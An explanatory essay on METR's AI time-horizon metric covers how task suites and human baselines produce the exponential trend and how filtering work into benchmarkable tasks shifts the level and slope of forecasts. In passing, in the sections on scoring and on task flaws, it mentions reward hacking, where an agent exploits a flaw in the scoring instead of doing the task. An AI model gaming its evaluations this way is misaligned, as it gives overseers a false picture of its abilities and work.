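# Task selection and the reliability of AI time-horizon trends

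## What a time horizon is and how the trend is drawn

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for more than thirty language models. When METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates, the points lie close to a steep exponential curve. The chart is now one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

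Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to address two problems with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A score of 70% on one benchmark has no clear relation to a score of 40% on another. Models also improve so quickly that a benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell the newer ones apart, so no single test could put a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 on the same scale. The time people take to complete a task offers a common unit. The researcher Richard Ngo had proposed describing AI systems this way in 2023, and Kwa and colleagues added a procedure for measuring it.

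### Tasks, people and models

The procedure starts with a task suite, the fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. The first suite held 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 software problems that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each assigned a length of eight hours. The team wrote the remaining 66 tasks, named SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), to measure models from before 2023, which were too weak to be measured with the longer collections. Each SWAA task is a single step of a software developer's work that lasts between one second and 30 seconds.

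The tasks vary widely in length. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. A program scores each of these tasks.

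METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

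Not every task length was set this way. The RE-Bench tasks are all rated at eight hours, and the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. People also often failed the longer tasks, and the mean leaves out failed attempts. Of 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. The later steps nevertheless treat every length as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that this simplification makes the error bars on each model's horizon somewhat too narrow.

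A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, see the results and continue. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR now runs six attempts per task, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. Each attempt is counted as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the results.

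### The success curve

Models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate. This relationship lets task length stand in for difficulty, but it may not hold for other tasks or models.

For each model separately, METR fits a curve of this form:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

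Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Human baselines fix t in advance, and fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

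METR's method resembles item response theory, which is used to analyse exams and also estimates the difficulty at which a candidate has an even chance of success. Item response theory infers a question's difficulty from how candidates do on it, whereas METR uses how long a task takes people. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three independent ones.

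The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Write p for the success rate of interest. With natural logarithms, the formula amounts to a statement about odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Taking the root of order β on both sides gives h/t = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Turning both sides upside down and multiplying by h then leaves the p-horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

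t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h, as it should.

For example, suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and a slope β of 0.6. To find its 80% time horizon, we raise 1/0.8 − 1, which is 0.25, to the power 1/0.6 and multiply the result, about 0.099, by 720 minutes. This gives about 71 minutes, a tenth of the 12-hour horizon. (The base of the logarithm matters when reading a published slope, because a β of 0.6 fitted with base-2 logarithms would put the 80% horizon at about 145 minutes.) Predicted success also falls slowly on tasks longer than the horizon, so the same model should still succeed on about 30% of tasks that take a person 48 hours.

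The two horizons were closer together in the 2025 data than in this example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. METR publishes both figures but not a 99% horizon. The formula would put the example model's 99% horizon at around 20 seconds, but checking this would take a great many very short tasks, and any broken ones could distort the result. The logistic shape is also a choice, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, get better predictions from a more flexible curve.

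### The line across models

By this stage METR has reduced each model to a single number. The last step is to take the logarithm of that number and fit a straight line to it by ordinary regression, with the model's release date on the horizontal axis:

log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor over equal periods of time. With natural logarithms and a slope of b, the doubling time is log 2 divided by b, or about 0.69/b.

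Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, each at or near the frontier at the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, the earliest model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or a little under twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, roughly seven months. Some of the early points required workarounds. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, for instance, so the team tested the closest surviving model and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

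The regression uses only the horizons and the dates, so the trend line doesn't show what kind of work the models failed at. Two models with the same horizon appear at the same height on the chart even if they failed at quite different tasks.

### How the suite has changed

METR has revised the suite twice. The 2025 version, TH1, has 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removing 15 and altering 53 others, for a total of 228. It removed or altered tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or they were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

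METR used the newer suite to re-estimate horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, so a trend line that starts in 2019 still takes its first points from TH1. The post-2023 doubling time was shorter on the new tasks than on the old ones, which METR attributed to a slightly different mix of difficulty.

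TH1.1 lasted less than a year. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The suite was close to saturation, where a model solves nearly every task and there are too few failures to locate the 50% point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the successor, TH2, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite and tasks that would take people far longer.

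Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the technology newspaper The Information that put the horizon of frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates. At the top of the scale, then, task lengths are no longer mainly measured times but informed judgements of how long a person would need.

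### Common misreadings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, states in its FAQ that the hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in only two or three hours. Conversely, running for a whole day does not show that an agent has a one-day horizon.

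The parts of a long task, in METR's sense, are connected, as when an engineer debugs a complicated system and each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

Tasks shorter than the horizon are not always safe to delegate, and assuming they are is a more serious mistake. The model in the worked example, with its horizon of 12 hours, would fail nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore reflects both luck on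 each attempt and which task the agent gets. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed tasks. Someone who delegates a two-hour job usually won't know beforehand which kind it is, and so has to check the result.

METR's baseliners are skilled, but they have not worked on the code before and know nothing of the project's history or the conversations that led to the task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the project may need much less time. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse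 than the maintainers' times would. The set was small, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but an employer who compares a horizon with an experienced employee's working day is likely to overrate the model by a wide margin.

Arguments about METR's chart often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the best models really have a horizon of a working week, or some fraction or multiple of it. The second is how fast the horizon grows, which depends on comparisons between models and can be answered soundly even if every individual horizon is off by the same factor. The third is what kinds of work either figure applies to. METR measured software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, nearly all of them self-contained and automatically scorable, but people usually use the chart to draw conclusions about whole jobs or AI research as a whole.

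## How work is filtered before it becomes a benchmark task

Most paid work could not enter METR's task suite as people normally do it. METR has to package each piece of work so that strangers and AI agents can attempt it repeatedly, and it has to time people on it and score every attempt, all at an acceptable cost. Work that meets these conditions is benchmarkable. When a job doesn't meet them, the developers usually cut the parts that don't fit and keep the rest, and they seldom reject the whole job.

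Suppose, for example, that about once a month a company's billing system charges a few customers twice, and a manager asks an engineer on the billing team to fix this. The engineer reads the complaints, asks the finance department which accounts it had to refund, and remembers that the outside payment processor changed its systems in the spring. The engineer finds that the billing system sends a charge again when the processor replies too slowly. The engineer repairs the code, agrees on refunds with finance, and checks for two months that the fault does not return. The work takes 60 hours in total.

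### From an assignment to a task

A benchmark task has to be self-contained. Kwa and colleagues chose units of work that need much less context than a typical job in the middle of a larger project. They use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For example, a software maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. In the billing job, the processor's change in the spring is context, so the developers must write it into the task or do without it. Even short work can depend on context. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of an email following up on a conversation about a project, which takes minutes to answer, but only for someone who knows what was discussed.

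The task must also be specifiable in writing. HCAST instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and they can refer to code, data and documents that come with the task. "Stop the double charges" would become something like "change the payment module so that repeated requests for one order produce one charge". Much of the original difficulty was in working out the second instruction from the first, which the task writer has now done. Packaging also adds work. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

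An agent can solve every HCAST task by editing text through a command line, so a task based on the engineer's work would replace the charts of payment traffic with log files or omit them. Kwa and colleagues explain that most HCAST tasks avoid images because current models are relatively better at text, so this filter partly reflects the models' strengths. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale objects that such choices make the tasks tractable for language models and remove the complex settings where people have an advantage.

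Filtering also removes interaction with other people. No task in the 2025 suite involves working with or against humans or other autonomous agents, although five require code that can withstand an adversary. The billing job loses the finance department, the payment firm, the decision about refunds, and the manager, whom the engineer could have asked what counts as a satisfactory repair. One of the study's main authors points out in a note for METR that, without such exchanges in the suite, there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean working for three years with a manager's feedback or entirely alone.

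METR runs each agent several times on each task and usually times more than one person, so every attempt must start from the same state and do no lasting harm. A live billing system doesn't meet these requirements, because the first successful repair would remove the fault for later attempts and a bad repair could charge real customers. The developers would have to build a copy with invented customers and a simulated payment firm that can be made to reply slowly.

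A program then has to score the result. For the billing task, hidden tests could delay the simulated firm's reply and count the charges that follow. They would not show whether colleagues could understand the new code or whether it would complicate next year's redesign. People can judge both, but their time is expensive. When METR tested agents on issues from its own software, maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt, and their scores correlated at about 0.9. Contractors needed eight minutes and agreed much less, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. Even at the maintainers' speed, scoring six attempts at each of TH1.1's 228 tasks would take about 80 hours per model, and the reviewers would have to know all the software involved.

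Building the task also costs money, so a developer on a budget would simulate one payment firm even if the real company used four. According to the note for METR, task construction and baselining are both "super expensive," and the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that the science benchmark GPQA had cost a hundred thousand dollars, and that benchmarks become more expensive to create as models improve.

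Finally, the task must be short enough that METR can pay someone to attempt it. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by the news site Transformer, reports that baseliners on HCAST earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. At that rate, one attempt at a month-long task of 167 hours would cost about $8,000 to $17,000 before bonuses. People often fail more than half their attempts at the longer tasks, so getting three successful baselines to measure the length of one task could easily take six attempts and cost $50,000 to $100,000. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that most of the original tasks take contractors no longer than that. The expense helps explain why METR has timed people on so few of its longest tasks, and it would certainly rule out the two months of watching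 for the fault to return.

### Filters that depend on the models

Developers also choose tasks with the models' current abilities in mind. According to the note for METR, the team, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If every current agent repairs the billing code, developers learn little from the task about the next generation, so they may add a second fault or leave the task out. A task that no model will pass for a decade isn't much use either.

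This selection is milder than that used for some other benchmarks. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that the best models of the day could answer. Kwa and colleagues did not try to make the HCAST tasks as hard as possible, and they wrote the SWAA questions before seeing how any model did on them. Selection bias is still possible, according to the note, even though METR tries to design tasks that are equally fair to humans and models.

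Developers also drop tasks they find broken or unfair. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 SWAA questions and discarded the five that more than one baseliner failed. This is sensible quality control, because a question that several professionals get wrong may have a faulty answer key. But professionals also disagree on questions that call for judgment, and the rule removes those too. For example, SWAA includes a question about which team in a company should investigate an alert, and people at real companies can disagree about the answer.

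For longer tasks, it can be hard to tell a flaw from a realistic difficulty. One HCAST task asks about "the AR report", but the report is named "ARA report". OpenAI's o1 model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. A reviewer could reasonably call the instruction faulty, but mistakes like this are also common in office work. A loophole in the scoring may also go unnoticed until an agent exploits it, so the flaws that reviewers find depend partly on the models tested.

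After all ten filters, the billing job has become a small program, a folder of logs, a paragraph of instructions and a set of hidden tests. A contractor might finish it in two hours. The task tests a skill the engineer did need, but only for perhaps two of the original 60 hours. An agent's success on it gives much less information about the work in the other 58.

### Five differences and a messiness score

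Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which limits the form of the answer and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves interaction with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Few can be failed through a single mistake, partly because such a failure would waste the hours METR had paid for. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it, whereas in real work customers keep placing orders while an engineer works on a billing system.

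The researchers defined a messiness score to measure such differences. Two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 factors that might make real work harder than benchmark work. Each factor present adds one point, so the score runs from 0 to 16. The table paraphrases the definitions and applies them to the billing job before and after filtering.

| Factor | Present if | Original job | Benchmark task |
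|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task comes from real work or represents a whole real task, and nobody has simplified it | Yes | No |
| Limited resource | Success depends on wise use of something the agent can't easily replenish | No | No |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting state | Yes | No |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker worker has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work | Perhaps | No |
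| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing | Yes | No |
| Unclear causes | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions produced an effect | Yes | No |
| Human scoring | A program alone does not settle the score | Yes | No |
| Unstated purpose | An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | Yes | No |
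| Unstated scoring rules | Gaps in the scoring description leave the best course of action uncertain | Yes | No |
| Opponent | Another agent or program exploits weak moves | No | No |
| No answer checker | The agent must do real work to check its own answer | Yes | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others live or manage several processes at once | Perhaps | No |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a tool | No | No |
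| Self-improvement | The agent must become permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No | No |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not know beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | No | No |

On this reading, the original job scores between 9 and 11 and the benchmark task scores 2. The tasks METR rated averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. A task that only requires giving the number of days in March 2022 would score 0.

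The messiness score is a rough measure. It weights every factor equally, and the researchers chose factors that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of 2025, which did succeed less often on the messier tasks. None of the 16 factors directly represents context. The engineer's memory of what happened in the spring doesn't add to the score, so two jobs can have the same score and require very different amounts of background knowledge.

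### Scoring, specification and background knowledge

Most tasks in METR's suite are easy to score, are cleanly specified, and need little background knowledge. Descriptions of benchmark tasks often treat these three properties as one, but other work can have any one of them without the others.

The manager's original request is easy to score, because a single database query can count the double charges in the next quarter. But it is not cleanly specified, because switching off card payments would bring the count to zero. Carrying out the request well also takes background knowledge.

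Now suppose the manager asks someone to write new colleagues a 200-word explanation of why the company chose its payment firm. The length, readers and subject are clear, but only someone familiar with the decision can write the explanation, and a program would struggle to judge its quality. Writing a short story that readers will enjoy needs no inside knowledge, but the request barely specifies the result, and a program can't reliably score it.

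A task can also be easy to score but hard for the agent to check. In two of the HCAST tasks, the agent must work out a hidden function but can't freely test its guesses. The scoring program can compare the agent's answer with the function, while the agent has no easy way to find out whether it is right. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of similar length, these were some of the hardest for models.

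Background knowledge can matter a lot even when the work is simple. One issue from METR's own software required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took about five minutes and a contractor took 93, while the agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues say that choosing low-context tasks partly corrects for how slowly outsiders work. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale replies that this correction makes the comparison fairer by making it less representative of most software development, where people know their code well. The blogger would put more context into the tasks and time people who already have it.

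Giving baseliners the background that employees have would make the suite a better guide to whole jobs, but it conflicts with limits on cost. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. Four 40-hour weeks of preparation at METR's hourly rates would cost $8,000 to $16,000 per baseliner before any timing began. The agent would need the same background in a form it could use, and much of what employees know has never been written down.

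### The dispute over realism

Witkin takes the five differences as METR's admission that many of its tasks are "extremely unrealistic". He credits the researchers for publishing the differences but objects to how they presented the results. He thinks the messier half of the tasks is more realistic, so its results should have been the headline. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks.

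Witkin is right that the headline figure describes filtered work, and a reader who sees only the chart would not know it. But the proposed headline, based on the messier half of the tasks, would not describe ordinary software work either. Those tasks passed through the same filters, and even the messiest has a messiness score of only 8, below the range for writing a research paper. Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so a low success rate on them partly reflects their length, not just their messiness.

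METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but the note by one of the study's authors answers this kind of criticism in general terms. According to METR, developers try to make tasks representative of the real world, but every benchmark has to trade realism against diversity, the fixed cost of building tasks and the variable cost of running them. A faithful copy of one company's billing department could use up the budget for dozens of smaller tasks. The suite would then represent billing more realistically but contain almost nothing else, and a model's horizon would depend heavily on how well it handled that one company. The team kept the 2025 suite small because it prioritized quality over quantity, and according to the note, the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

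This explains well why the suite looks as it does, but it does not show that the tasks that passed the filters can stand in for the work that was removed. Even if the resulting bias would be too expensive to remove, it still affects the results, and its size has to be estimated from tests on other kinds of work.

### What TH2 loosened

With TH2, METR loosened the limit on task length by relying mostly on estimates of how long people would need. It no longer has to pay someone to work through every long task before adding it to the suite, but an error in an estimate now becomes an error in the task's length.

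METR's November 2026 update also relaxed the requirements for automatic scoring and exact specification. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. No instruction can fully specify in advance what would make a new evaluation useful, and a researcher has to spend time judging whether it is. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments, which also requires judgment. The models did poorly on both. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report on the update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

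Other filters still appear to apply to these two exercises. METR can assign both in writing and repeat them without harming anyone, and neither requires months of shared history with colleagues. An equally open-ended version of the billing task could ask for a better payment system and have an expert judge the design, yet still leave out the finance department, the live customers and what the engineer remembers from the spring.

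## How task selection changes the level and the slope of a trend

The difference that filtering makes can be expressed as a ratio. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours on a benchmark but only 75 minutes on the target work, meaning the body of real work about which someone wants a conclusion. The benchmark horizon is 32 times longer, so the gap factor, written g, is 32:

target horizon = benchmark horizon / g

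Base-2 logarithms turn the division into a subtraction and count everything in doublings:

log₂(target horizon) = log₂(benchmark horizon) − log₂ g

On METR's logarithmic chart, the target horizons would form a second line below the first. If the gap factor g is 32, that line is five doublings lower. The lines are parallel if g is constant and diverge if g grows.

### A constant gap

Subtracting a constant lowers a line without tilting it, so with a constant gap the doubling time is the same on target work as on the benchmark. Every milestone arrives later by the time it takes models to make up the gap:

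delay = log₂ g × doubling time

For illustration, suppose the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and the doubling time is four months, round numbers close to those reported for the best models in late 2026. Let the milestone be 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. On the benchmark, models need about 2.1 more doublings to reach it, or about 8 months. On target work, they start from 75 minutes and need about 7.1 doublings, or about 28 months. The delay is 20 months, and it would be the same for a milestone of a week or a year.

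A forecaster needs only a rough estimate of g, because doubling it from 32 to 64 adds only four months to the forecast date of a milestone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal company data and gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at an 80% success rate. Using one ratio instead of the other would move the forecast date by less than six weeks.

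A gap in level causes a shorter delay when progress is faster. With a doubling time of seven months, a 32-fold gap takes 35 months to close, compared with 20 months when the doubling time is four months. Kwa and colleagues use this kind of arithmetic when they write that measurements off by a factor of ten would still imply agents capable of much of today's days-long or weeks-long software work in under a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at their doubling time of 207 days.

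This applies only to forecasts. An employer deciding what to delegate this month has to account for the full gap, because a model with a 75-minute horizon on the company's work will fail most day-long assignments, however fast its horizon is growing.

### A growing gap

Now suppose the gap doubles r times a year. If the benchmark horizon doubles every D months, it doubles 12/D times a year, and the growing gap cancels r of those doublings:

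yearly doublings on target work = 12/D − r

In the example, the benchmark horizon doubles three times a year. If the gap doubles once a year, the target horizon doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months and the 167-hour milestone is 42 months away. The table shows other rates, all starting from a gap of 32.

| Change in the gap | Doublings a year on target work | Doubling time on target work | Time until a 167-hour target horizon |
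|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 3.5 | 3.4 months | 24 months |
| Stays constant | 3 | 4 months | 28 months |
| Doubles every two years | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 34 months |
| Doubles every year | 2 | 6 months | 42 months |
| Doubles every six months | 1 | 12 months | 85 months |
| Doubles every four months | 0 | None | Never |

Every row has the same benchmark trend, so someone who looked only at METR's chart could not tell whether the target horizon will reach one month in 28 months or stay at 75 minutes.

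METR also could not keep measuring the benchmark horizon for long. If the gap doubles yearly, the benchmark horizon will be about 62,000 hours, or 31 working years, by the time the target horizon reaches one month. Nobody can build and time tasks of that length, so a forecaster would be comparing real work with an extrapolated benchmark horizon.

Training that rewards models for passing automatic checks could widen the gap by improving them faster on benchmarkable tasks than on other work. But the gap can also grow when training doesn't change.

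### Stronger selection on longer tasks

Filters may remove more features of real work from long tasks than from short ones. Choosing the right file from a list of four is much the same in a benchmark as in an office. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, but a month of work usually involves other people, as Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 study, points out in a January 2026 note for METR. As models improve, their 50% point moves to longer tasks, where the gap between benchmark tasks and real work may be larger.

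Suppose that a model succeeds on 10-minute benchmark tasks as often as on typical work that takes people 6 minutes 40 seconds, which makes the benchmark tasks 1.5 times easier. Suppose also that 10-hour benchmark tasks are six times easier, equivalent to typical work of 100 minutes. A model series whose benchmark horizon rises from 10 minutes to 10 hours has improved 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings. Its horizon on typical work has risen from 6 minutes 40 seconds to 100 minutes, which is 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 4.1 months, the climb took about 24 months, and the horizon on typical work doubled every 6.2 months.

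The same calculation works at any length if the gap grows as a power of task length, g = c × t^k, where t is the length of the benchmark task. The doubling time on target work is then D/(1 − k). In the example, the gap rises fourfold while length rises 60-fold, so k is log 4 / log 60, or about 0.34. The gap at the models' horizon then doubles about once a year, even though no task has become easier or harder.

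Researchers could test for this bias with existing models. If selection is stronger on longer tasks, each extra hour of task length adds more difficulty in target work than in the benchmark, so one model's success rate should fall more steeply with length on target work. With k at 0.34, a benchmark slope β of 0.6 would correspond to a slope of about 0.9 on target work. The test is imperfect because target tasks of equal length may vary more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do, which would flatten the target-work curve.

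Errors in the human times can change the slope of the trend in the same way. Witkin argues that METR's baseline errors differ with task length. Short tasks have a natural minimum time, while engineers with the relevant specialism might finish the long ones much faster. If so, the true range of task lengths would be narrower than the measured range, and the true doubling time would be longer.

Some known errors have the opposite effect and make the measured trend too shallow. For example, baseline times on short tasks include the time baseliners spent reading instructions. If this accounts for half of a 10-minute baseline and almost none of a 10-hour baseline, the increase in the example is 120-fold instead of 60-fold, and the doubling time falls from 4.1 to 3.5 months. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility, which the available data could not test, that stronger baseliners worked on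 the harder tasks. Their speed would make those tasks look too short, which would also make the measured trend too shallow.

Kwa answers that METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even an error that varies with length would barely affect the doubling time. This is a good answer for the long-run trend, since a bias that changes fourfold over the full range lengthens the doubling time by about 18%. But if the same change falls within a 60-fold stretch, as in the example, it lengthens the doubling time over that stretch by about 51%. The recent part of the trend is therefore more sensitive to such a bias. It also rests on the longest tasks, whose human times are more often guesses, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Kwa reports a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks,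 it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Even within METR's own suite, task difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 is for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could again become unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the suite. A different selection of long tasks could then change the slope of the trend without any change in the models.

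### When mixed work has no horizon

A gap factor only makes sense if the model has a horizon on the target work. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks and assume that a model's average chance of success always falls as those tasks get longer. On some kinds of work, however, the chance is not 50% at any length.

Suppose that a share s of the target work is benchmarkable and that the model follows its usual success curve there. To keep the example simple, suppose it fails at everything else. Its success rate on the mixture is

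success probability = s × σ(β(log h − log t))

where log is the natural logarithm. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the horizon on mixed work:

t = h(2s − 1)^(1/β)

With a benchmark horizon h of 40 hours, a slope β of 0.6 and a benchmarkable share of 70%, the bracket is 0.4. Raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.22, so the 50% horizon is about 8.7 hours. If the share is 60%, the horizon is only 2.7 hours. If it is 40%, there is no solution, because the model fails at least 60% of tasks of every length. A 50% horizon requires a benchmarkable share above 50%, and an 80% horizon requires one above 80%, so the model with the 70% share has no 80% horizon.

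In this formula the mixed horizon is a fixed fraction of the benchmark horizon, so both double at the same rate. Successive models could make no progress on 30% of the work and still produce a trend on mixed work as steep as METR's. The same doubling time on more realistic tasks would therefore not prove that models were improving at every part of them. Researchers would have to check whether newer models had begun to succeed at the kinds of task that earlier models always failed.

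The benchmarkable share probably also depends on task length. If it is 90% for one-hour tasks and falls steadily to 50% for 100-hour tasks, even a model that completes every benchmarkable task cannot have a horizon above 100 hours on the mixture. The mixed trend would flatten as it approached that ceiling, while the benchmark trend kept rising.

Total failure on the rest of the work is an extreme assumption, and relaxing it has a large effect. In the case with a 40% share, a model that succeeds at 20% of the non-benchmarkable tasks, whatever their length, has a horizon of about 18 minutes. If that 20% rises to 30%, the horizon rises to about four hours, with no change on the benchmark. A gap can therefore close very quickly once models begin to succeed at non-benchmarkable tasks, and a long period without progress on mixed work would not guarantee slow progress the next year.

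The horizon is also not a useful measure when task length barely predicts success. Kwa cites OpenAI's finding that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, did not correlate with models' success, although price should roughly track the hours involved. A model that succeeded at 45% of jobs of every length would have no 50% horizon, and one that succeeded at 55% would have an infinite horizon.

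When success declines only gently with task length, a small change in the success rate can produce a large change in the estimated horizon. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that models' success on text-based work tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. With a slope β of 0.6, a rise from 60% to 70% would take the horizon from 2.9 to 6.2 hours, about one doubling in fifteen months. With a slope of 0.1, the same rise would take it from about 86 hours to about 7,200. Nguyen and Fithian describe human time as a poor predictor of success in this data, which suggests a shallow slope, so the success rates are a better guide here than any horizon calculated from them.

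### The argument over slope and level

In a note for METR, Kwa describes the most important results of the 2025 study as the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which a straight extrapolation reaches 167 hours. The exact horizon of any particular model matters less. Epoch AI, which stresses how much horizons differ between fields, also gives more weight to the doubling time than to the current level.

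The statistical case for this view is strong. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon goes up, and the error largely cancels when models are compared with each other. Similarly, in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

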